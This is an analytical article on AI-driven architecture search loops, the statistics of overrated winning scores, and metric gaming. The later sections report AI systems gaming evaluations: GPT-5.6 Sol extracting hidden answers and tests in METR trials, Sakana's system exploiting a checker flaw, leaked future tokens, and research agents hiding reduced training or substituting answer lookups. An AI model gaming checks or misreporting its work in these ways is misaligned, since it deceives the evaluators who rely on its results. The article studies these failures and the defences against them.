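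One reason to use a judge is that benchmarks don't penalize needless complexity, which matters to people who maintain shared code. Under the rules for Karpathy's nanochat leaderboard on GitHub, the maintainers weigh ugly or bloated code against the improvement it brings. But they do this after training time is measured, and their opinion doesn't change the reported time. In ASI-Arch, the judge's opinion is part of the score, so a design can outrank one that did better on both loss and benchmarks.

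The squashing gives the judge more influence as the search goes on. One extra point on the judge's scale adds 1/9 to $J$, which is more than a measured term can still gain once it exceeds 8/9. Xu and colleagues found that the growth in fitness slowed after about 900 trials, although loss and benchmark scores were still improving. They had designed it this way to encourage more refined and varied designs late in the search. The judge's ratings kept rising. The designs may have improved in ways that the benchmarks miss, or the loop may have drifted towards whatever the judge rates highly. Finding out which would require comparing the judge's ratings with the results of larger models.

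The benchmark term is also weak because models with 20 million parameters can hardly do the tasks. DeltaNet at that size averages 36.23% on seven multiple-choice tests. Random guessing would average about 36.9%, since three of the tests offer two options, one offers three and three offer four. Differences between scores are therefore mostly noise, and the loss is the only one of the three terms that clearly measures model quality at this size.

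### From 1,773 trials to five models

The search passed its candidates through trials of increasing size.

| Stage | Parameters | Training tokens | Designs trained | Designs that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 20 million | 1 billion | 1,773 | 1,350 |
| Verification | 340 million | 1 billion | about 150 | 105 |
| Final comparison | 1.3 billion | 15 billion | 5 | – |

Seventy-six percent of the candidates beat DeltaNet, although the 2021 re-test by Narang and colleagues found that few published changes to the transformer helped. The rate is high partly because most candidates descended from designs that had already beaten DeltaNet. A child that keeps its parent's advantage counts as another success even if its own change does nothing. To pass, a candidate also had to get a better rating than DeltaNet from the judge.

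Xu and colleagues call the 105 survivors state of the art. All of them had a lower loss and a higher average score than both DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet at 340 million parameters. These models were trained on only about three tokens per parameter, so the test favors designs that learn quickly early in training. Xu and colleagues report that the number of such discoveries grew almost linearly with the number of trials, and conclude that more compute reliably produces more discoveries. But a constant success rate with a fixed threshold always produces a straight line, so the trend doesn't show that the best design kept improving at the same pace.

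The published scores show how well the smallest trials predicted results at the next stage. Nine of the 105 designs share a generated name with another, which leaves 96 with unambiguous results at both sizes. Across these 96, the correlation between results at 20 million and 340 million parameters is about 0.5 for training loss and about −0.06 for benchmark accuracy. All 96 had already passed both stages, which lowers both correlations. Still, the near-zero benchmark correlation is consistent with the small models answering mostly at random.

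### How much better the winners are

For the final comparison, Xu and colleagues used eight accuracy benchmarks that had guided the search and six new ones. DeltaNet averaged 51.04% across all 14. The table shows differences from DeltaNet in percentage points and includes Mamba2, another efficient human-designed architecture, as a reference.

| Model | Search benchmarks | New benchmarks | All 14 |
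|---|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet | −0.67 | −0.46 | −0.58 |
| Mamba2 | +0.71 | −0.13 | +0.34 |
| FusionGatedFIRNet | +1.52 | +0.25 | +0.97 |
| HierGateNet | +0.83 | +0.66 | +0.75 |
| ContentSharpRouter | +0.68 | +0.45 | +0.57 |
| PathGateFusionNet | +0.86 | −0.11 | +0.44 |
| AdaMultiPathGateNet | −0.02 | +0.19 | +0.07 |
| Average of the last five | +0.77 | +0.29 | +0.56 |

Xu and colleagues emphasize that the best discovered model gained nearly three times as much as Mamba2. They also take the average gain of 0.29 points on the new benchmarks as confirmation that the search did not simply overfit to the old ones. A more sceptical reading is that selection inflated the 0.77-point gain on the eight old benchmarks. The search kept designs partly because they scored well on those benchmarks, and some of the high scores came from luck or quirks of the tests. On this reading, 0.29 is the better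 estimate of the real gain.

The five discovered models' lead over DeltaNet falls from 0.77 points on the old benchmarks to 0.29 on the new ones, but this drop is not good evidence that the first figure was inflated. Mamba2, which the search didn't select, also loses its lead over DeltaNet on the new benchmarks, so perhaps this kind of improvement just raises scores less on the new tests. Against Mamba2, the discovered models lead by only 0.06 points on the old benchmarks and by 0.42 on the new ones, whereas overfitting would make the lead shrink. Selection on noisy scores must still have inflated the 0.77 figure to some extent.

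Chance is a larger problem for both readings. The results include only one figure per architecture, with no spread across seeds. Zhao and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 0.21 points between seeds, on 12 benchmarks and at nearly the same model size. If the noise is similar here, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.30 points. The gain of 0.97 would then be about three standard deviations and probably real, even after allowing for its selection as the best of five. Mamba2's gain of 0.34 would be only slightly more than one standard deviation, so the "nearly three times" ratio would be uncertain. If Mamba2's true gain were 0.3 points higher, the ratio would drop to 1.5.

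Individual benchmarks also have a large influence on the average score. Scores on one of the new tests, QA4MRE, move in steps of 0.83 points, which implies that it has 120 questions. Two more correct answers on that test would raise the average by about as much as the whole gain of 0.29. Gated DeltaNet was 0.94 points better than DeltaNet at 340 million parameters but 0.58 points worse at 1.3 billion, and most of that deficit comes from a single yes-or-no test.

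All the models trained on the same number of tokens, but the five discovered designs process between 18% and 32% fewer tokens per second in training than DeltaNet and need between 42% and 99% more memory. Xu and colleagues consider their speed to be in the same practical range. But in the time it takes to train one of the five, DeltaNet could process between 21% and 48% more text, which might well raise its accuracy by half a point. The results support a modest gain per token but don't establish a gain for the same training time.

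Xu and colleagues repeated the search in two shorter runs with a different language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The sum of the three fitness terms reached 2.52 and 2.43 out of a possible 3, which shows that the loop makes similar progress each time, as measured by its own score. These runs don't measure how much one architecture's accuracy would vary if someone trained it again.

A separate experiment tested whether lessons from the search apply elsewhere. The system summarized what the 105 designs had in common and used the resulting rules to modify three other efficient architectures. Average accuracy at 340 million parameters rose by 0.35 points for Mamba2, 0.14 for HGRN2 and 2.05 for GLA. GLA went from 45.55% to 47.60%, about the same as unmodified Mamba2 and HGRN2, so the rules seem to have added something to GLA that the other two already had.

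### Genesys keeps the AI reviewer out of the score

*Language Modeling by Language Models* (Cheng, Clark and Richardson, 2025) describes Genesys, a search loop that uses AI opinion to decide which proposals to test. One agent writes a research proposal, another reviews and scores it, and only proposals with high enough scores are coded. A design's fitness is its average benchmark performance across tasks and model sizes, and doesn't include an AI judge's score. A biased reviewer can still keep good ideas from being tried, but it can't inflate the fitness of a tested design.

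Genesys produced 1,162 designs and trained 1,062 of them, at sizes from 14 million to 350 million parameters. It has a fixed budget for each size, with fewer models trained at larger sizes. Cheng and colleagues report that the best designs outperformed known architectures such as GPT-2 and Mamba2 on six of nine common benchmarks. This is weak evidence that the designs are better, because if each benchmark were a coin toss, a design no better than its rival would win at least six of nine about 25% of the time. Choosing the best of more than a thousand designs makes such a result even more likely to occur by chance.

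Much of the engineering in such systems goes into producing code that runs. Genesys represents each architecture as a tree of small units. It can replace one unit or combine units from two parents, and it writes and checks the new code one unit at a time. This raised the share of valid designs by about 86 percentage points over asking a language model for the whole design at once. ASI-Arch's checks have a similar effect. In a comparison with OpenEvolve, a general-purpose search system, each system made 120 attempts, and 37.4% of ASI-Arch's were usable, compared with 8.3% of OpenEvolve's. ASI-Arch's best design had a loss 6.4% below DeltaNet's, while OpenEvolve's best was 0.9% below. Part of that lead comes from ASI-Arch having more usable designs to choose from, about 45 compared with about 10.

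### The Stanford automated executor

After seeing AI ideas lose their appeal once people carried them out, the Stanford group automated that work. Their paper, *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026), describes an executor that takes an idea in plain language and returns a score. A language model writes ten versions of the code changes the idea requires in parallel and gets up to two chances to repair any that don't fit the existing code. The executor runs the first version that fits.

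An idea's score also depends on which model writes the code. For one of the two tasks, 84% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's ideas gave a valid result when the same model wrote the code, but only 42% did when GPT-5 wrote it. A failed trial can therefore mean that the idea was bad or that the model couldn't implement it.

The pre-training task came from the NanoGPT speedrun, which has a target loss of 3.28. During the search, every model trained for 25 minutes, and the score was the reciprocal of its validation loss. Si and colleagues had to block ways of cheating on this task, because models had several times changed the attention mechanism in ways that leaked future tokens. The post-training task was to improve GRPO, a method that trains an existing model by rewarding correct answers, in this case to mathematics problems. The score was accuracy on a fixed set of problems.

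The search worked in rounds of 80 ideas for pre-training and 50 for post-training. In the second round, half the ideas were variants of earlier successes and half were meant to be entirely new. The share of variants then grew. The method resembles AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for improving programs. Within ten rounds, the search found a pre-training recipe that reached the target loss in 19.7 minutes, compared with 35.9 for the starting code. For post-training, it raised accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%. The best student on a Stanford course with the same assignment had reached 68.8%.

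How good these two results look depends on the human comparison. In post-training, the search roughly matched one good student. In pre-training, its best recipe took more than nine times as long as the human speedrun record of about 2.1 minutes. But the search started from weak code and ran for only ten rounds, and cutting the time by 45% is much easier from that starting point than from a record. Si and colleagues did not test whether either recipe helps at a larger scale.

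Results from earlier trials improved later proposals. With GPT-5 as the proposer, three rounds of search clearly beat 240 ideas generated without feedback. But only Claude Opus 4.5 kept improving with more rounds, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off early.

Si and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which changes the proposing model itself so that it produces more ideas like the successful ones. They used it on Qwen3-30B, a smaller open model. The average post-training accuracy of its ideas rose from 25.3% to 34.3%, counting ideas that failed to run as zero. The best idea in each round didn't improve. In pre-training, the model settled on two safe suggestions: replacing one normalization method with another, and averaging the parameters from different points in training. These two accounted for 51 of 128 ideas at the start and 119 by the end.

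The scoring rule explains much of this. In pre-training, an idea that matched the starting code would score 1/3.255, or about 0.31, while an idea that crashed would score 0. The average rose from 0.194 to 0.246. If every working idea had matched the starting code, the share of working ideas would have risen from 63% to 80%. The model could therefore raise its average by suggesting ideas that were easy to program. A laboratory that tests hundreds of ideas and keeps one needs the best idea to improve, and rewarding the average does little to favor the risky ideas this requires.

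### Autoresearch

In March 2026, Karpathy released a much simpler loop called autoresearch. According to its instructions on GitHub, only three files matter. The first prepares the data and measures the result, and the agent may not change it. The second contains the whole model and its training code, all of which the agent may change. The third holds the agent's instructions, which the user writes and revises. The agent makes a change, trains for exactly five minutes and checks the validation loss in bits per byte. If the loss falls, the changed code becomes the new baseline. Otherwise the agent discards the change and tries something else.

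Karpathy ran the loop for two days on a small nanochat model that he had already tuned by hand. Fortune (2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), which retells Karpathy's own account, adds that the small model had a depth of 12 and that the combined changes also improved a depth-24 model. The time to match GPT-2 fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, or about 11%.

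Testing the changes on a deeper model was important because a five-minute trial favours whatever helps early in training. The larger run took far longer and measured performance on a different target, and the gain remained. But it tested the 20 changes together, so it doesn't show that each one contributes. The average saving per change was only about 0.6%, and some changes may do nothing or even harm the larger model. Prime Intellect found such cases in its own autonomous speedrun experiments. After its agents had assembled a record recipe, Prime Intellect had them remove one component at a time and readjust some settings. This improved the record by about 20 steps, because some of the components had been slowing training.

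### Tuning, recombination and new ideas

Critics argued that autoresearch was mostly an elaborate way of tuning settings. One commenter on the online forum Hacker News wrote that Bayesian optimization, a standard statistical method for choosing settings, would have found the vast majority of autoresearch's changes much faster. The project's creator replied that he had considered the name "autotune", and that the agent does tend towards tuning without more specific instructions. He still preferred "autoresearch" because the agent can learn from results as it goes and rewrite any part of the code.

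A second round gave some support to both sides. The time to match GPT-2 fell again, from 1.80 to 1.65 hours. Most of the changes were tuning, but some were new pieces of architecture that no search over existing settings could have found, including a kind of gate and an extra connection between layers. But the agent had taken its inspiration from work that people had already tested. Karpathy wrote on Hacker News that he had told it to look for ideas in modded-nanogpt, the code behind the human speedrun.

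In the Stanford study, Si and colleagues had a language model sort the ideas into tuning, which changes existing settings, and algorithmic changes, which need new code. Claude Opus 4.5 produced 800 pre-training ideas, about 730 of them algorithmic. The best algorithmic idea reached a loss of 3.141, and the best of the roughly 70 tuning ideas reached 3.147. GPT-5's tuning ideas had an average loss of 3.254, about the same as the starting code, while its algorithmic ideas averaged 3.894, which is far worse. Yet its best algorithmic idea beat its best tuning idea, at 3.170 compared with 3.195. New code usually makes results worse and occasionally beats tuning by a small margin, so it is worth trying only when researchers can run many trials and reliably identify the best ideas.

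Several of these ideas closely resembled research papers from the previous three months, although the models had no tool for looking papers up. This suggests that models can propose the kinds of change that human researchers are currently pursuing. It doesn't show that the ideas work, since published ideas can fail too. In *Continually Self-Improving AI*, Yang (2026), a co-author of the study, draws the fairly narrow conclusion that AI can search through more configurations of a learning algorithm than human researchers can explore by hand.

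ASI-Arch mostly recombined known parts. Xu and colleagues had a language model trace each component of the 1,773 designs to its source. It attributed 51.7% to the notes on published papers, 38.2% to the analysis of earlier trials and 10.1% to original ideas. Among the 105 best designs, the share from original ideas was only 6.6%, and the share from earlier trials was 44.8%. These labels are one model's guesses, but the designs fit the pattern. The best ones rely on gates and convolutions, and rarely on exotic parts such as mechanisms borrowed from physics. All five finalists send information along several parallel paths and use gates or similar rules to control how much of each passes through.

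People still provided much of the understanding behind this. They chose linear attention as the field and DeltaNet as the starting point, set the rules for a valid layer, and selected about 100 papers to summarize. AI may be able to take over selecting the papers. When GPT-5.5 compiled the notes, a short run scored a total of 2.55, compared with 2.52 for a matching run that used the human selection. The two repeated runs with identical notes differed by more than that. But the knowledge in GPT-5.5's notes still came from human research.

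Measurement replaced expert judgment in deciding which of the 1,773 designs was worth keeping, but it has not yet shown why the winners work. Qiu and colleagues could explain their gate because they changed one thing at a time and then tested the explanation by restricting the gate's range. FusionGatedFIRNet differs from DeltaNet in several ways, including independent gates on its local and global paths and an adjustable memory for each head. The Analyzer estimates the effect of each part by comparing related designs, which avoids controlled experiments but can mistake chance differences for effects. Removing the parts one by one, as Prime Intellect did, would show what each contributes but would require at least one more full run per part.

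## Why the best-scoring proposal is often overrated

When a search tests a thousand proposals and reports the highest score, that score can be too high for two reasons. First, the highest of many noisy measurements is usually partly due to luck. Second, a proposal can raise the score without improving the target, which is called metric gaming. Repeating the measurement usually reveals a lucky score, but it doesn't reveal metric gaming, because a proposal that exploits a flaw in the test will do so every time.

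### How much of the winner's gain is luck

Write $g$ for a proposal's true gain over the baseline and $x$ for the gain that one run shows. The difference between them is noise. Suppose that true gains vary around zero with a standard deviation of $t$, and that the noise has a standard deviation of $s$. The evaluator sees only $x$ and estimates $g$ as some fraction $k$ of it. The average squared error of this estimate is

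$$(1-k)^2t^2 + k^2s^2,$$

because the estimate misses a share $1-k$ of the true gain and takes in a share $k$ of the noise. The error is smallest when $(1-k)t^2 = ks^2$, which gives

$$k = \frac{t^2}{t^2+s^2}.$$

Statisticians call $k$ the shrinkage factor. If noise is the only difference between the proxy and the target, $k$ equals the square of the predictive validity $r$.

Suppose the true gains of 1,000 proposals in validation loss have a standard deviation of $t$ = 0.002, and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of $s$ = 0.003. That much noise is not unusual, since repeated runs of the ordinary transformer in the 2021 re-test by Narang and colleagues had a standard deviation of 0.005. The measured gains then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.002^2+0.003^2}$, or 0.00361. The highest of 1,000 lies about 3.24 standard deviations above zero, so the winner shows a gain of about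 0.012. The shrinkage factor is 4/13, or 0.31, so on average only 0.0036 of the winner's measured gain is real and the rest is noise.

| Proposals tested | Winner's measured gain | Winner's true gain, on average | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0055 | 0.0017 | 0.0038 |
| 100 | 0.0090 | 0.0028 | 0.0063 |
| 1,000 | 0.0117 | 0.0036 | 0.0081 |
| 10,000 | 0.0139 | 0.0043 | 0.0096 |

Testing more proposals still finds better ones. The winner of 1,000 has only about a 2% chance of being worse than the baseline, but its score overstates how good it is.

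Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They showed that whoever picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased. When all the options are equally good, the winner's estimate is too high by about 0.85 standard deviations of the noise with three options and by about 2 with thirty, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. The disappointment is smaller when the options really differ. This still held after Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected some faulty simulation figures, and it agrees with the formula, since $k$ approaches 1 as $t$ grows.

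The example assumes that the average proposal neither helps nor harms. If most proposals do harm, the estimate should shrink towards the average proposal's effect instead of zero. For example, if the average proposal raised the loss by 0.004, the winner's measured gain would be 0.0077, but its true effect would on average be slightly worse than the baseline.

The formula also requires a value for $t$, which nobody observes directly. The evaluator can estimate it by subtracting the noise variance from the variance of the scores, but a small error in the noise estimate can change the result a lot. If the seed noise is 0.0033 instead of 0.003, the shrinkage factor for the same scores is 0.16, and the estimated true gain drops from 0.0036 to 0.0019. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) also warns that shrinkage leaves some bias when the assumed spread of true values is wrong.

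A single shrinkage factor also reduces the estimate for a breakthrough too much. With $k$ = 0.31, a measured gain of 0.030 would shrink to 0.009, although noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 could hardly produce a gain that large. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) addresses the same bias in online experiments, where companies often use one test both to choose a change and to estimate its benefit. Its statistical model lets the amount of shrinkage differ between experiments, so a few outstanding results can keep most of their measured effect.

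### Fresh seeds and noise floors

The simplest correction is to train the winner again with new seeds and ignore the score that made it the winner. The new scores didn't influence the choice, so they are right on average. In the example, the mean of nine new runs has a standard error of 0.001, which is small enough to distinguish a gain of 0.0036 from one of 0.0117. The baseline also needs repeated runs.

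The bias returns if the evaluator uses the fresh scores to choose again. If the ten best proposals each get four fresh runs and the evaluator picks the one with the highest fresh average, that average will be about 0.0015 too high. The evaluator then needs another set of runs, for the final choice only, to get an unbiased estimate.

Lucky scores cause more harm in a search loop that compares each new proposal with the best score so far. In the example, the current best has a recorded gain of 0.0117 but a true gain of 0.0036. A new proposal with a true gain of 0.0060 is much better, but it has only about a 3% chance of beating the recorded score in a single run, so the loop would almost always discard it. If the loop re-measured its current best with enough fresh seeds to get close to 0.0036, the new proposal would beat it about 79% of the time.

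A noise floor is a measured estimate of how much the score changes when only the random seed changes. Jain and Linares (2026), in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, built one into an automated search for spacecraft controllers. A language model adjusts the settings of a training script, and before each run it must record its hypothesis and a numerical result that would count as failure. A separate audit then measures the seed noise for the problem, retrains the best configuration on fresh seeds, and removes the model's changes one at a time to see which ones matter.

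The audited controller beat the baseline by many standard deviations of seed noise on both test problems, a rendezvous between spacecraft and a docking manoeuvre that had to stay outside a forbidden zone. A random search over the same settings found no acceptable docking controller. Gains this large would probably survive a much less careful check. Architecture searches need noise floors more, because their gains are often about as large as the noise.

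A comparison with the noise floor also has to account for the number of proposals tested. If all 1,000 proposals in the example did nothing, the best would still show a gain of 0.0097, more than three standard deviations of the noise. To let a useless winner through only 5% of the time, the threshold would have to be about 3.9 standard deviations. Retraining the winner avoids this problem because the fresh runs test one candidate instead of a thousand. But the audit takes its noise floor from the baseline, which can be too low for a new design if that design is less stable, as HybridNorm was at 3 billion parameters.

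### How a validation set wears out

Fresh seeds don't remove all the luck, because every run is still scored on the same validation text. That text is only a sample, and a proposal may happen to suit it. To remove this kind of luck, the evaluator should score the chosen proposal once on a final test set that wasn't used in the search.

Reusing a validation set can inflate scores more than picking the best score does. Imagine 5,000 yes-or-no questions whose answers are decided by coin tosses. The best of 1,000 random answer sheets will score about 52.3%. Someone who sees all the scores can do much better by reversing every sheet that scored below 50%, which raises the average to about 50.6%, and then answering each question by majority vote. The small advantages add up, so the vote scores about 64% on these questions, though it would still score about 50% on new ones.

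What matters is how much information about the validation set gets back to whoever designs the next model. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, use a standard bound to express this. Suppose the feedback can lead the designer to at most $M$ different models, and the validation set has $n$ examples. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the validation score of every one of these models lies within

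$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of its true accuracy. A detailed score can steer the designer in many directions, which makes $M$ large. A reply that says only whether the new model beat the best so far keeps $M$ much smaller. With 5,000 examples, 50 attempts and at most seven improvements, the bound is 2.4 percentage points for the first model and 4.7 for the seventh improvement.

In practice, reused validation sets have stayed much more reliable than the coin-toss example suggests. Bertran and colleagues review two studies from 2019. In one, researchers built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which the field had reused for years. Accuracy fell on the new images, but improvements on the old sets mostly carried over. The other study compared public and final rankings in more than a hundred machine-learning contests and found little serious overfitting. One proposed explanation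 is that the competing models are so similar that they amount to far fewer independent attempts than their number suggests. However, a 2025 reanalysis of tuning experiments found that overfitting to the validation set was common and usually mild, but occasionally bad enough to select settings worse than the defaults.

### Research agents and their validation data

Bertran and colleagues tested whether AI research agents overfit. Claude Opus worked on eight tasks, from image recognition to training a language model, for up to several hundred rounds each. The researchers told it only to try a range of approaches, and showed it its validation scores but not the validation examples. They kept a further set of examples hidden, and scores on the two sets rose together on all eight tasks.

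Another experiment tested whether the agent's successes depended on details of the validation set. A second agent summarised the winning strategy in at most 32 tokens, and a third rebuilt the model from only that summary and the training data. The rebuilt model came within 5% of the original's score, or beat it, at 38 of 41 checkpoints. One language-model strategy with about 30 changes from the default settings still worked when summarised in 16 tokens, which named little more than the network's size, the optimizer and a few standard choices. A summary that short cannot record quirks of individual validation examples. In another version of the experiment, the agent was told only whether each model had beaten the best so far, and it did at least as well on the hidden examples.

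The same agents overfitted badly when the researchers gave them the validation examples and told them to maximise the validation score at all costs. For several tasks, the researchers also used smaller validation sets or added wrong labels. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the hidden score, often because the agent had trained the model on validation examples. The rebuilding test, now with summaries of up to 128 tokens, flagged all 38 and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 64.

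These results suggest that an agent which sees only scores will not usually overfit on a large scale. They are weaker evidence about small gains. A tolerance of 5% on a loss of 3.28 is 0.16, more than ten times the winner's measured gain in the earlier example. For the classification tasks, Bertran and colleagues calculated confidence intervals of ±0.6 to ±2.5 percentage points, too wide to confirm a gain of half a point. An architecture search that chooses between proposals with such small gains still needs an untouched test set, even if its agents behave well.

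### The winning code and the idea behind it

A score measures one program, but a laboratory often wants to know whether the idea behind it is good. *The Implementation Lottery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) measured how far a program's score can differ from the quality of its idea. Language models made 3,048 attempts to implement simple ideas on 31 tasks that involved classifying the rows of a data table. The ideas included filtering out some of the columns and stopping training early. Each idea had a fixed description that left some choices to the programmer.

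The main comparison used 18 of the tasks. For each task, a model wrote five programs for each of four ideas, and the idea with the highest average score won. Ning and colleagues then tested that idea's best program on new data, along with twelve new implementations of the same idea. They did this twice, once with an agent that could make only four calls to the model and once with an agent given a longer session to read and edit the code. The table shows gains over the baseline in percentage points of accuracy.

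| What they measured | Restricted agent | Freer agent |
|---|---|---|
| Winning program, on the data used to choose it | 0.72 | 1.48 |
| Winning program, on new data | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| New implementations of the same idea, on new data | 0.10 | 0.35 |

The drop from the first row to the second is mainly the effect selection bias predicts, although the programs also had slightly more training data in the final test. The drop from the second row to the third is the advantage of reusing the winning code rather than rewriting the idea. It is 0.38 points for the restricted agent (95% interval 0.08 to 0.82) and 0.45 points for the freer one (0.05 to 1.12). The second row is therefore the relevant estimate for a laboratory that plans to run the winning program, while a laboratory that plans to rewrite the idea for a larger training system can expect something closer to the third.

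A few tasks account for most of the premium. On the median task, it was only 0.03 points for the restricted agent and 0.02 for the freer one. Ning and colleagues also repeated the analysis using only programs that a language model judged faithful to the description. The freer agent's premium then averaged 0.33 points, but only 0.01 when one task was excluded. On most tasks, then, it hardly mattered whose code the evaluator used.

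Different programs for the same idea varied by about one percentage point, while between 69% and 83% of the programs scored exactly the same with all three seeds. This affects how an evaluator should spend a fixed number of runs. Let $\sigma_M$ be the variation between programs and $\sigma_R$ the variation between seeds. With $J$ programs per idea and $K$ seeds per program, the variance of the idea's average score is

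$$\frac{\sigma_M^2}{J} + \frac{\sigma_R^2}{JK}.$$

Running more seeds reduces only the second term, while testing more programs reduces both. In this study, a second seed would have been worthwhile only if writing and checking a program had taken at least 9 times as long as running it, and it actually took about 3 or 4 times as long. Training a language model usually takes far more resources than writing the code, so the case for using each run to test a new program is even stronger there.

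Ning and colleagues found no clear evidence that judging each idea by several programs that implemented it led to better choices than judging it by one. Many of the ideas had scores too close for the choice to matter. In a typical case, twelve programs for one idea got between 138 and 140 of the same 160 test items right. The study covers small classification problems and four kinds of idea, and nearly all the programs came from one family of models. Implementations of a new architecture may well vary more, because details such as the starting weights can decide whether a layer trains at all.

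### Three routes to a gamed score

Using more seeds, data and programs reduces the influence of chance but does little against metric gaming, which mostly happens in one of three ways: information about the answer leaks into the model, the timer or checker is faulty, or the metric leaves out something that matters. None of these requires an intention to cheat. NIST, the US standards agency, describes the same problem in training, which developers call reward hacking, where a model arrives at an unintended solution because it earns a high reward.

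To save time, evaluation code usually passes in a whole stretch of text at once and relies on the attention layers to keep later tokens out of each prediction. A proposal that rewrites these layers can accidentally let later tokens in, for instance by averaging each token with its neighbours on both sides. This gives the model part of the answer it has to predict, as happened in the leaks that Si and colleagues had to block.

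Even a small leak can distort a result without making the improvement look suspiciously large. Suppose a model has a loss of 3.28 and a flaw reveals the next token at 1% of positions. The loss at those positions drops to almost zero, so the average falls by about 0.033. That is nearly three times the lucky winner's gain in the earlier example, but smaller than the real gain of 0.045 from the gate on the weighted sum.

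Faulty checkers have produced much larger errors. In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that rewrites kernels, the low-level programs that run on graphics processors. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that outside analysts could not reproduce the speedups. The company then admitted that its system had found a memory flaw in the evaluation code that let it avoid the check for correct results in some cases. Techmeme quotes a Nikkei Asia interview in which Sakana's chief executive said the real improvement was closer to 10% to 100%.

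*KernelBench v0.1*, from the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab, describes such a flaw in KernelBench, a collection of kernel-writing tasks. Some kernels do nothing, but the evaluation code can still find a correct answer because it reads the output from reused memory, which may hold the result of an earlier calculation. In other cases, a model wrote a new kernel but never called it, using an existing library function instead.

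The third route needs no flaw in the code. Chandran, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AutoResearch at Production Scale*, ran loops modelled on Karpathy's autoresearch for twelve weeks at Amazon, with more than 220 experiments on book recommendations. One system sorted millions of books into clusters, smaller clusters within those, and so on. Its main metric, weighted coherence, combined the average similarity of the books within a cluster at the first three levels:

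$$0.5\,L_1 + 0.3\,L_2 + 0.2\,L_3.$$

The agent raised this score by allowing more clusters. Books in smaller clusters are more similar to each other, but many of the deeper clusters ended up with a single book, which is useless for browsing. The metric didn't include cluster size.

Chandran and colleagues call this failure metric fixation. They limited the number of levels and added a measure of how usable the clusters were, but none of the 15 runs met the targets for coherence, genre purity and typical cluster size at the same time. They conclude that the three goals conflict and that more tuning would not have solved the problem. Their paper also reports that coherence rose to 2.1 times the level of a hand-tuned system. That figure alone doesn't show that the clusters were twice as good, because the agent could easily inflate coherence.

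### When cheating changes the measurement itself

How evaluators treat gamed results can matter more than anything else in an evaluation. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same standard set-up. On one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. On another it put code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

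| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | – |

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure underestimates the model if it could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving these attempts out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the middle interval is so wide. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It also notes that the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the figures depend on the test as well as the model.

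Shortcuts can also make a good idea look bad. In *Beyond Execution*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined 30 attempts by AI agents to reproduce machine-learning research. When an experiment was hard to run, agents sometimes used less data or less training without reporting it. When a component failed to learn, some agents replaced it with a lookup function that already contained the answer, which makes a method look better than it is. Others tested a method at a scale too small to show its advantage and concluded that it didn't work. A search loop that relied on those results would drop a sound proposal, with no reason to test it again.

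### Defences and what they miss

The first defence is to freeze the evaluation code so that the agent can't change how it is scored. Bertran and colleagues also kept the validation examples out of the agent's workspace, since an agent can ignore an instruction not to look at them. But freezing the code preserves any flaws in it. Sakana's system exploited an existing weakness, and Amazon's agent inflated coherence without touching the evaluator.

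A causality check tests whether a model's predictions use information from later tokens. The evaluator runs the model on two texts that are identical up to some position and different afterwards. The predictions up to that position must be the same. Si and colleagues used a stricter method for final validation, in which the model predicted one token at a time, before the later tokens were part of its input. This is slower because the model must process the text step by step instead of all at once. Neither method would detect validation text in the training data.

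An alarm for implausible gains can catch some of the rest. The hardware limits how fast a kernel can run. An H100 can move roughly 3.35 terabytes per second to and from its main memory, so a kernel that must read one gigabyte and write another needs at least 0.6 milliseconds. If the timer shows 0.05, something is wrong with the measurement. Loss has no such clear limit, and the leak worth 0.033 would pass unnoticed. An alarm can also go off for a legitimate result, such as the near-zero losses that Brunborg's lookup table produced on some passages, so someone should inspect the code rather than reject the result automatically.

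In an ablation, the evaluator removes one part of a proposal and measures what changes. Jain and Linares do this for every change the agent made, which identifies the changes that produce the gain and leaves a person less code to inspect. Ablations need many runs when the effects are small. With noise of 0.003, measuring an effect of 0.002 to within 0.001 takes nine runs, so checking twenty changes takes about 180. If two changes do the same job, removing either one alone has no effect, so both appear useless. An ablation also can't distinguish a leak from a real improvement, because removing either one makes the gain disappear.

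Independent reimplementation is better at exposing leaks, because someone who rebuilds the proposal from a description, in separate code, is unlikely to repeat an accidental bug. This is why the rebuilding test of Bertran and colleagues worked. But a failed reimplementation doesn't prove the original result false, because the new version may just be poor. Yu, Xu and colleagues try to reduce this uncertainty by listing the required components, data and training budget in advance and then checking the structure of the code against the list. A successful reimplementation doesn't rule out gaming either. Anyone who followed the Amazon agent's recipe and allowed more clusters would get the same high coherence and the same useless clusters.

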